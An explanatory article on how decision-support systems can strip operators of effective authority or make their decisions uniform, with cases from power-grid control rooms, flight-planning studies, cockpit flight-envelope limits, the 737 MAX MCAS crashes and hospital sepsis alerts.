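# How decision-support AI can bypass operators' judgement or make their decisions uniform

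## Decision support, operators and authority over a decision

Decision-support AI is software that selects, scores, recommends or prepares a decision that a person then has to make. Engineers who study such work call that person an operator, whether a nurse, an air traffic controller, a pilot, a dispatcher in a power-grid control room or a police officer. The operator stays formally responsible for the result, but sometimes the system, or rules built on it, determines the outcome whatever the operator thinks of the case, which is known here as bypass. Homogenisation is a separate effect, in which shared advice makes operators' decisions on the same cases more alike.

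Whether a system is decision support or full automation depends on who makes the decision and has little to do with the algorithm. On a hospital ward, for example, a program may read each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and warn the nurse when the pattern resembles early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse examines the patient and then calls a doctor or dismisses the warning. If the program used the same calculation to order antibiotics itself, the ward would have automated the decision.

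*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes software that its developers first trained to run a power grid without human involvement and then built into an assistant for operators. When a line is at risk of overload, the assistant takes under three seconds to propose several ways of switching the connections between lines, with a projection of what each would do to the live system. The operator compares the proposals and confirms one for execution. The designers left this last step to a person to preserve human control and accountability.

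### Stages and levels of automation

Between a machine that does nothing and a machine that does everything lie many arrangements, and the usual way of ordering them comes from a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the simplified form that later became standard, it runs roughly as follows:

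1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
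10. It selects and acts without reference to anyone.

Levels 2 to 5 are decision support in the ordinary sense. Level 6 is a borderline case, and at level 7 and above the person learns of a decision after the fact, if at all.

The scale suits a machine that proposes actions, but it fits the sepsis warning poorly, because the warning gives the nurse information about the patient without proposing what to do. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, addresses this by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. On the ward, sensors and software do most of the gathering and analysing, while the nurse chooses and acts. The grid assistant also prepares options for the operator, and once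 the operator confirms one, machinery can do the switching.

One task can also move up the scale over time. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) discusses the division of airspace into sectors, which air traffic supervisors split or merge as traffic and staffing change. Supervisors now do this without an integrated support tool. In the planned system's lower modes, they would evaluate its recommendations, ask for explanations and adjust the plan. In a higher mode, "management by consent", the system would act once a person approved (level 5 on the older scale). In the highest mode, it would act alone and people could only revise what it had already done. Some designers instead give the operator more to do than accept or reject a single recommendation. GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical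 Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room, shows evidence for and against a range of options.

Critics have faulted the ten levels for treating control as a fixed quantity, so that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. A more important limit for the question of who decides is that a level describes what the operator is allowed to do. An operator may be allowed to refuse every recommendation and still have no influence on what happens.

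### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or refuse a decision. A job description, a statute or the buttons on a screen will usually show who has it. Effective authority is how much the outcome depends on the operator's judgement. No document records it, so one has to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the operator had judged the case differently but the case and the system's output had stayed the same.

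A dispatcher can have the authority to veto an action without having time to check it. Mussi and colleagues describe the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:10 and the switching that would relieve it takes six minutes, so the last time to decide is 14:04. Suppose also that the assistant works at level 6 and displays its chosen action at 14:02, then carries it out at 14:04 unless the dispatcher vetoes it. She has two minutes to decide, but checking the action in a simulator takes her five.

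She would have reached her view of the action at 14:07, three minutes after the switching began, so it would have gone ahead whether she judged it sound or dangerous. By this test, she had full formal authority over the action but no effective authority. If the display had appeared at 13:55, she could have refused for a reason, without any change to her rights.

She could veto the action without checking it. That would change the outcome, but it would reflect a general distrust of the assistant, not a judgement about this line on this afternoon. The test concerns her judgement of the case, so a working veto button is weak evidence of effective authority.

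A dispatcher's effective authority over many decisions is a matter of degree. It depends on how often her choice prevails when, left to herself, she would have chosen something other than the assistant's proposal. That may be in nine such cases out of ten, or four, or none. Cases where she and the assistant would have agreed anyway don't help measure her authority, because the outcome would be the same whichever of them had decided. A log full of approvals is therefore compatible with almost any degree of effective authority.

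Timing shut the dispatcher out of the decision, and a rule or a piece of software can do the same. But an operator may also have the time, the right and the information to refuse the system's advice, and still adopt it regardless of what she would have concluded alone. Her final judgement is then the system's recommendation, so asking what would have happened had she "judged otherwise" has to refer to the judgement she would form from her own evidence. If that judgement could have gone either way without affecting the outcome, the system has bypassed her.

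### Automation bias

Psychologists study much of this deference as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook problems the system misses, despite available contrary evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on experiments that included simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or even though that information contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. On the ward, a nurse makes a commission error by starting the sepsis procedure because of a warning, although the chart shows that the blood result belongs to another patient. Walking past a confused and clammy patient because no warning has appeared is an omission error.

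Under this definition, following a machine's error counts as bias only if there was "available contrary evidence". If a nurse follows a wrong warning when nothing at hand contradicts it, calling that bias would blame the nurse for the machine's failure. The bias is not confined to beginners. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats it together with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that seems reliable. Complacency appeared in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Such competing tasks are normal on a ward or in a control room.

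Researchers call reliance on advice appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. They measure this by comparing the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the traditional scheme, in which a person who starts out right, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong has over-relied. One who starts out wrong, receives right advice and stays wrong has under-relied. Without a record of the first decision, researchers cannot tell an operator misled by bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake unaided.

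### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why an operator's capacity to judge may decay even when everyone wants to preserve it. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable, automates whatever can be automated, and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

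Taking over from automation requires skills that operators don't practise while it runs. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few adjustments, but after long monitoring the same operator makes it swing back and forth around the target, as an inexperienced one would. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve quickly only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in during an emergency has no time for this. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average despite having had less practice.

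Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automation effectively. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Organisations also install computers because they make decisions better or faster than people, so an operator cannot check in real time that those decisions are correct and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

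*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that draws on other people's studies and includes no measurements of how fast skills fade. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response rather than an operator's decision. She thought a plant that could not have one should not exist if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her remarks on advice are the most relevant to decision support. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who generates the actions herself, and gets no practice in thinking the problem through. If the operator only carries out instructions from the screen, the computer might as well work the controls directly.

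### Measuring the influence of advice

For decisions that take the form of a number, such as a risk or a forecast, there is a standard measure of how far advice moves a person. Experimenters ask for a first estimate, show the advice and ask for a final estimate. They then compute

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, is advised that it covers 500 km and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. People occasionally overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly record those values as 1. The measure does not work in this form for yes-or-no decisions, so many studies instead measure how often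 people switch to the advised answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

The formula has a direct link to effective authority. Write *w* for the weight of advice and rearrange:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × advice.

If *w* stays the same and a person's first estimate rises by 10 km, their final estimate rises by (1 − *w*) × 10 km, which is 5 km at a weight of 0.5 and 0 km at a weight of 1. So 1 − *w* is a fair measure of the person's effective authority over a number, as long as nothing else intervenes between the final estimate and the outcome.

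The measured weight that people give to advice varies with the task and the people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the typical mean, which implies that people usually favour their own view. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) showed general practitioners written cases of hypothetical patients with the output of a real cancer-risk calculator, and found that on average the doctors gave their own judgement and the calculator equal weight. Some of the doctors had read beforehand that the calculator was meant to aid referral decisions, not determine them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave a single company AI a weight of 0.38. When a second, personal AI also gave advice, a fitted model put only 0.35 of the total weight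 on the forecaster's own first estimate. Even so, the final forecasts were more accurate on average. Whether giving advice more weight improves a decision depends on how accurate the advice is.

The average weight people give to advice can also mislead. Love and colleagues point out that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. That person keeps full authority over most cases and none over the rest. In their experiment, where 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display, the most common pattern was to average one's own estimate with the advice, but some participants behaved differently.

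All of these measures describe one person at a time, so they cannot detect homogenisation. Suppose two doctors put the same patient's risk of bowel cancer at 2% and 10%. Both then see a score of 6% and move halfway towards it, to 4% and 8%, which shrinks the gap between them from eight points to four. Each doctor's record shows a weight of 0.5, so a supervisor who read either record alone would see a doctor who had considered the advice and kept a view of her own. Detecting the narrowing requires comparing the doctors' estimates for the same patient with each other and with what they would have said without the score. Homogenisation can also occur without bypass, as in this example, where both doctors keep half their influence. Bypass can occur without homogenisation too. If dispatchers at ten grid companies were each bypassed by a different system, their actions might vary as much as before.

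## Forms of assistance, from filtering information to acting automatically

Decision-support systems differ in how much they decide before the operator starts to judge a case, from very little for a program that comments on a plan the operator has already made to everything for one that acts by itself. Most systems fit one of the seven designs below or combine several of them. The designs are only roughly ordered by how much they decide, because a strict filter can decide more than a recommendation the operator is free to ignore.

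| Design | What the operator sees | What disagreeing requires | What silence or delay leads to | Effect it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the operator's plan | Objections to a plan she has made | Keeping the plan | Her plan stands | Mild homogenisation, if unusual plans always draw objections |
| Alert | A warning that something needs attention | Dismissing it, or finding a problem without one | The process runs on unchanged | Homogenisation of what operators notice and miss |
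| Filtering and ranking | Part of the information, or all of it in order of priority | Searching for what is missing or far down the list | Nobody examines the hidden items | Bypass for hidden items, and homogenisation |
| Set of options | Several actions with their predicted effects | Choosing another option or devising one | No action | Homogenisation, if all operators get the same set |
| Single recommendation | One proposed action | Rejecting it and devising an alternative | No action | Homogenisation, and bypass once approval becomes routine |
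| Default with a veto | An action due at a set time | Vetoing it in time | The system acts | Bypass |
| Automatic action | A report afterwards, or nothing | Reversing the action, if that is possible | The action stands | Bypass, and homogenisation if many operators share the system |

Criticism comes first among these forms of assistance because the operator has to commit to a plan before the software responds. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as programs that take a problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and critique that solution. Such programs can work with limited knowledge; one might detect that a route leaves too little fuel without being able to plan a good route itself. The operator still has to do the planning, so this saves her little time.

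In busy workplaces, it matters a great deal whether a suggestion takes effect when the operator doesn't respond. Flyways, a program for airline dispatchers (the ground staff who plan and follow flights), sends an alert when a small change to a route would, for example, save seven minutes. The magazine Aerospace America reported that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. If the program had instead entered every change unless a dispatcher objected, each suggestion that a dispatcher was too busy to read would have gone through. Far more than 32% might then have taken effect, even if dispatchers' opinion of them was no higher. At the far end of the table, the system acts before anyone can object, as when a patient's readings trigger an automatic call to a hospital emergency team.

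### Why filtering is hard to contest

An operator who receives a bad recommendation can look for reasons to reject it, but she cannot examine information that a filter has hidden from her. Suppose a ward has 40 patients and the software lists the eight it rates most likely to deteriorate. The nurse has time to examine eight people, so she examines those. The software leaves a ninth patient off the list because his readings are normal, so she does not see that he has turned pale and confused, which would have worried her at once.

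She never assessed this patient, so her judgement could not affect what happened to him. The software bypassed her without her approving or rejecting anything, and no log will record a disagreement. To discover the mistake, she would have to check the other 32 patients, which is the work the list was supposed to save. A ranking keeps all 40 names on the screen, but if she has time for only eight patients, she is almost as unlikely to see the ninth as if the name were hidden.

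Filters also affect everyone who uses them. In an interview for Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Zoran Savic explained that dispatchers used to check the weather by hand for every phase of a flight. Software now monitors conditions in the background and raises an alert only when they deteriorate, with the most severe alerts first. This spares dispatchers a great deal of repetitive checking, but it also means that whoever sets the thresholds decides which changes deserve their attention. Dispatchers who work with the same thresholds will tend to overlook the same changes. Because they don't see what was filtered out, they can hardly dispute a particular omission, though they can dispute the thresholds in advance.

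### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

To compare designs fairly, researchers need to give similar people the same cases and data and change only the form of help. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) did this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who had on average 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning one version of a planning tool, then thought aloud while working through four cases in which bad weather lay across the route of an aircraft in flight.

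Every version had maps of the current and forecast weather and calculated the fuel and time for any route. Ten pilots used each version:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a new route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in the details.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
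- The automatic version had both of these tools, and it also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. It calculated this route for no turbulence and no rain at all.

The researchers chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. A western route was better, and the program would find it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three with the constraints version and four with the automatic version.

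Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer NASA report on the study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. This overstates the strength of the result, because the counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The records of what the pilots said and did are more informative than the count.

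Those records show that nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those with the constraints version. Several of the nine noted the eastern suggestion, produced a western route of their own, and then saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of that route. They rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the suggested route without asking what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the plan he had selected.

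The computer's suggestion therefore did harm when pilots fell back on it. They tested their own idea severely but hardly tested the computer's, so when their own failed, they were left with the computer's. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this because it suggests that people have stopped thinking. The label might lead a designer to try to make pilots explore more, even though these pilots had already explored more than anyone else.

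In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, and all 30 pilots went round it to the north. Nine of the ten pilots using the constraints version took the exact route the computer proposed, as did nine of the ten using the automatic version. Of the ten using the sketching version, only two chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

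The need to draw the route explains much of the gap. To place the next leg, a pilot had to zoom in on the point where the aircraft could turn south towards its destination. There he saw how close the shorter path came to the forecast storm, and he wondered aloud whether the storm might move. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country and found it acceptable, whether they had asked for it or the computer had offered it. The researchers had expected suggestions to reduce attention to uncertainty in general but had not foreseen it in this case, and they remarked that they had made the same oversight as their pilots.

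In the first case, 18 of 20 pilots with access to a recommendation flew the same path, while those without one chose more varied routes. This homogenisation did no evident harm, since the short route and the wider ones were all reasonable. In the third case, the pilots who sketched also chose much more varied routes than the others, but some of that variety had no value. One pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another, who chose one navigation point at a time, arrived at the poor eastern route without a misleading suggestion.

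In the second case, from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's help was clearly useful. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that side had headwinds and the north had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel, and three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. Nine of ten in the constraints version and all ten in the automatic version went north. Pilots who followed the computer benefited from wind data they might have forgotten to check.

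The fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had fewer plausible routes and no clearly right answer. Passing north of the storm saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, while passing south gave more protection if the storm grew. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third of all the pilots preferred the southern route. Layton and colleagues concluded that because pilots weigh fuel against safety margins differently, designers should let them build their own alternatives even when the computer makes suggestions.

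*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the same team then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith and colleagues (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion that arrives while a person is still forming a view of the problem affects how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor suggestion can push the person strongly towards a poor decision.

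After the pilot study, the team had proposed letting flight crews and dispatchers look at each other's proposed routes. The result for dispatchers matters for this remedy because such a check works best when the second person is likely to notice what the first one missed. If pilot and dispatcher both started from the same computer-generated route, they may well have overlooked the same storm.

### Evidence for and against several options

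Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer could show the best route of each kind, one north of a storm and one south, and leave the choice to the pilot. Having to choose might make pilots look at the weather data again. But Layton and colleagues warned that people could fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

In a later version of this idea, the system shows evidence for and against each option. The computer scientist Tim Miller named this approach evaluative AI in a 2023 paper. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite GridOptions, which belongs to the Dutch transmission company TenneT, as an example, and argue that the approach makes operators less likely to rely on a system too much or too little.

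GridOptions helps operators deal with power lines likely to overload the next day. Operators can often relieve such a line at no cost by changing how lines connect inside substations. The lines meet at conductors called busbars, and opening the switch that couples two busbars splits the substation in two, which reroutes current through the grid. A plan specifies how every substation should be arranged at each step of the day.

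There are far too many plans for anyone to inspect. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the tool, which covers nine substations. If each substation had one arrangement with its coupler closed and three with it open, the nine together would have 4⁹ = 262,144 possible arrangements at any moment. The developers allow at most three open couplers at a time, which in this example would leave 1 + 27 + 324 + 2,268 = 2,620. A plan may also switch arrangements during the day, so there are vastly more possible plans than arrangements.

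The software first estimates the load on the lines for every permitted arrangement and every step of the day, both with the grid intact and with any single component out of service. It drops arrangements that would overload a line and keeps those that stay safe for long stretches, while making sure that each part of the day has enough of them. It then treats the day as a network of possible moves from one arrangement to the next and gives each move a cost:

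cost = *w*₁ × *c*₁ + *w*₂ × *c*₂ + … + *w*₅ × *c*₅.

The five *c* terms, all of which operators want to keep low, are the load with the grid intact, the load after a failure, the number of times switching takes place, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching at each change. The weights *w* express how much each term matters. For any set of weights, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the plans with the lowest weighted total. The program repeats this with many randomly drawn sets of weights because the trade-off an operator will prefer tomorrow can't be known in advance.

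### How the options come to differ in kind

Taking the best-scoring plans from this collection would give the operator a poor set of options. Suppose three plans switch substation A at slightly different times and bring the most heavily loaded line down to 82%, 83% and 84% of its limit. A fourth plan switches substation B and brings the line down to 88%. A list of the top three would contain only variations on the same idea. If the operator knows a maintenance crew will be working at A, she can't use any of them, and the list would leave out the plan at B, which would have worked.

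Quality-diversity optimisation avoids this by keeping the best solutions of each kind, even when they score lower than many solutions of another kind. GridOptions groups plans by the substations they switch. From each group it keeps the plan that does best on each of the five objectives, the plan with the best average, and a few plans with the fewest switching times. In the example, the operator would see the 82% plan for A and the 88% plan for B. There are usually four or five groups, which gives about 20 to 30 plans for a day.

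A more exact simulation then checks these plans, and the operator sees them in a table. The table shows the highest load on any line, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers for each plan and hour, with warning colours for values that pass a threshold. The operator can sort and filter the plans and open the detailed results for any hour. One option is to leave all the couplers closed, which operators prefer when grid conditions allow.

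This evidence concerns only plans the software produced. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that the tool lacks a way for operators to enter their own plan and compare it with the others. The tool also gives no measure of how uncertain its results are. An operator who suspects the solar forecast is wrong can reject a plan for that reason, but the table will not help her work out which plan a forecast error would harm least. The pilots had the same difficulty when the program treated the storm forecast as certain.

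In practice, operators also chose from a more fixed set of plans than the method suggests. Calculating new plans every evening took too long and would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it. Viebahn and colleagues therefore ran the search for diverse plans separately, using historical days, and gave operators a shortlist. The software tests that shortlist against each new day's forecast, and the team revises it with the operators about once a month. Familiar plans are easier to judge, which strengthens the operators' authority over the choice among them. But every operator works from the same list, and on an unusual day the best plan may not be on it.

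The published measurements of GridOptions cover only the plans it proposes. Viebahn and colleagues found that these plans, often quite simple, reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20% and are significantly better than those operators usually consider. They give no figures on which plans operators chose, how often they chose something else, or whether they noticed a bad plan. For GridOptions, the claim that evaluative AI reduces misplaced reliance therefore rests on the tool's design. The Texas case is a reason to test that claim, because the pilots had a second route in front of them and still discarded it on a single criterion. But they had seen one suggestion first and produced the alternative themselves. GridOptions presents its plans side by side, which may lead to a fairer comparison.

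Later work has brought more of the operators' judgement into the search. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, use four objectives meant to reflect how transmission companies decide, one of which is to limit the time the grid spends away from its reference arrangement. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed arrangements to operators and asked them "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software.

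When operators explain in interviews why they reject an arrangement, their reasons can become constraints on what the system proposes. This spares them many proposals that no one in a control room would accept. But an operator judges an arrangement with particular circumstances in mind, and the constraint can filter it out of what her colleagues see in other circumstances, when one of them might have wanted it.

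## When a rule or the machine takes the decision away

Operators using GridOptions can reject every plan it shows them. Under other arrangements, the machine may act regardless of what the operator does, a protocol may require the operator to follow the machine's advice, or an employer may penalise operators who depart from it.

### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Since the 1980s, some airliners have been designed to bypass the pilot within narrow bounds. In an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or taking a load above 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), however far the pilot moves the stick. The two limits correspond because the load in a level turn, measured in g, is 1/cos(bank angle), which is just over 2.5 g at 67 degrees.

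Boeing's 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but its limits are soft. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, and the pilot can bank further by using more force.

The two makers differ over whether a pilot will ever have a good reason to go past the limit. Regulators require an airliner to withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g without breaking. A pilot about to hit a mountain might sensibly risk damaging the aircraft to avoid it, but a hard limit prevents that. Supporters of soft limits can point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The recovery put about 5 g on the aircraft and damaged it badly, but the crew landed it in San Francisco.

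The argument for hard limits is that when software prevents a stall, the pilot can use the aircraft's full performance without having to judge how close it is to stalling. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain pulled the stick fully back just before the aircraft touched the Hudson River. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the limits allowed him to do this without risking a stall, but that the same software had also weakened the aircraft's response to his last attempt to raise the nose.

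A hard limit can act wrongly when its sensors fail. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar wrong readings. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls when it grows too large. The computers discarded the third sensor's correct reading because it disagreed with the other two. They then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots had to hold the stick back to fly level until they switched off one of the units that supplied the data, which disabled the limit.

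### How MCAS kept lowering the nose

The 737 MAX had a system that depended on a single sensor and could act again and again. Boeing called it the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It was conventional software with no AI in it. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, which sit further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. It worked as follows:

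1. MCAS came on when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the sensor showed too high an angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so as to lower the nose. The stabiliser moved 0.27 degrees a second for a little over nine seconds, or 2.5 degrees in all. Two such movements without a correction took it close to the end of its travel.
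3. The pilot could stop the movement and reverse it with thumb switches on the control wheel.
4. Using those switches also reset MCAS. Five seconds after the pilot released them, it started again if the sensor reading was still too high.

This cycle works when a high reading is real, because lowering the nose brings the reading down. A faulty sensor's reading stays high, so the cycle keeps repeating. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. The captain reversed the movement more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. A pilot who undoes only 2 of every 2.5 degrees is left with 2.5 degrees of uncorrected movement after five rounds. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

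On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column triggered switches that cut power to the stabiliser and stopped any nose-down movement, so pilots did not have to know why it was moving. Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was running, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. A pilot's natural response of pulling back therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

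The one remedy left to pilots was a pair of switches on the central console that cut electric power to the stabiliser. Another crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and had landed safely. Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure after the crash, and the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed it in March 2019. But the stabiliser was already well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser without power. They switched the power back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

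*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor paper on human oversight, attributes the two crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but that poorly describes a captain who reversed the system's action more than 20 times. The pilots correctly judged that the nose should come up and had formal authority to raise it, but they had no effective way to do so in the seconds available. Boeing's corrected version compares both sensors, acts once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column.

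### Sepsis alerts that become orders

A protocol that requires people to follow a machine's output can have the same effect as a machine that acts alone. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, gave a well-known example to The Wall Street Journal in June 2023, which Becker's Hospital Review summarised. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she was sure that it was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after such a flag unless a doctor approved an override, and she could have faced discipline if she overrode it wrongly. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and added to his costs, and the test was negative.

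The hospital disputed her account of the rules. It told the Journal that an alert was a starting point and that the protocol was recommended but not required. It said nurses who disagreed should use their clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that they would not be disciplined for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts could be honest. A hospital may have a policy that permits refusal while the nurses on a ward believe it does not, and they act on that belief. Even on the hospital's account, a nurse who disagrees has to contact a doctor, a step that complying does not require.

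The negative result is weaker evidence against the protocol than it seems, because sepsis can kill within hours and a sensible rule will order many tests that come back negative. Leukaemia can distort the blood counts that an alert may depend on, but it also makes infection more likely. A hospital could reasonably decide to accept extra blood draws rather than rely on each nurse's confidence.

That reasoning fails when the protocol calls for something dangerous. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order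 because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them prescribed dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart's judgement changed the outcome only because he was willing to defy an order and a doctor happened to be within earshot. The software had only raised a flag, which the protocol and the charge nurse turned into an order. The hospital would not discuss the case and said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

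A rule can also dictate how nurses spend their time without dictating treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still requires staff to go and assess each one. In National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), he said that following up false alerts could take close to an hour, which he would rather have spent with patients he knew were very ill. Kaiser told Scientific American that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams.

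How much a protocol should bind people depends partly on the accuracy of the model behind it. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside evaluations of models that Epic, the largest supplier of US hospital records software, builds into its product. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. The sepsis model reached 0.65 and the model for general deterioration reached 0.79, where a coin toss would achieve 0.5. Epic replied that most of these evaluations concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had done well at four health systems. An alert from a model with an AUROC of 0.65 is a reason to look at a patient again, but a weak basis for an order that a nurse may not refuse.

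### How many nurses can refuse

Surveys give some idea of how common such cases are, though the organisations behind them have a stake in the results. The 2023 survey cited by Becker's Hospital Review came from National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, and covered 1,042 nurses. Of these, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Within that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor to do so, and 31% said they could not override it at all.

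The percentages in the second step apply only to about 250 nurses, so the 31% who could not override amount to roughly 78 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. The answers cover staffing as well as treatment.

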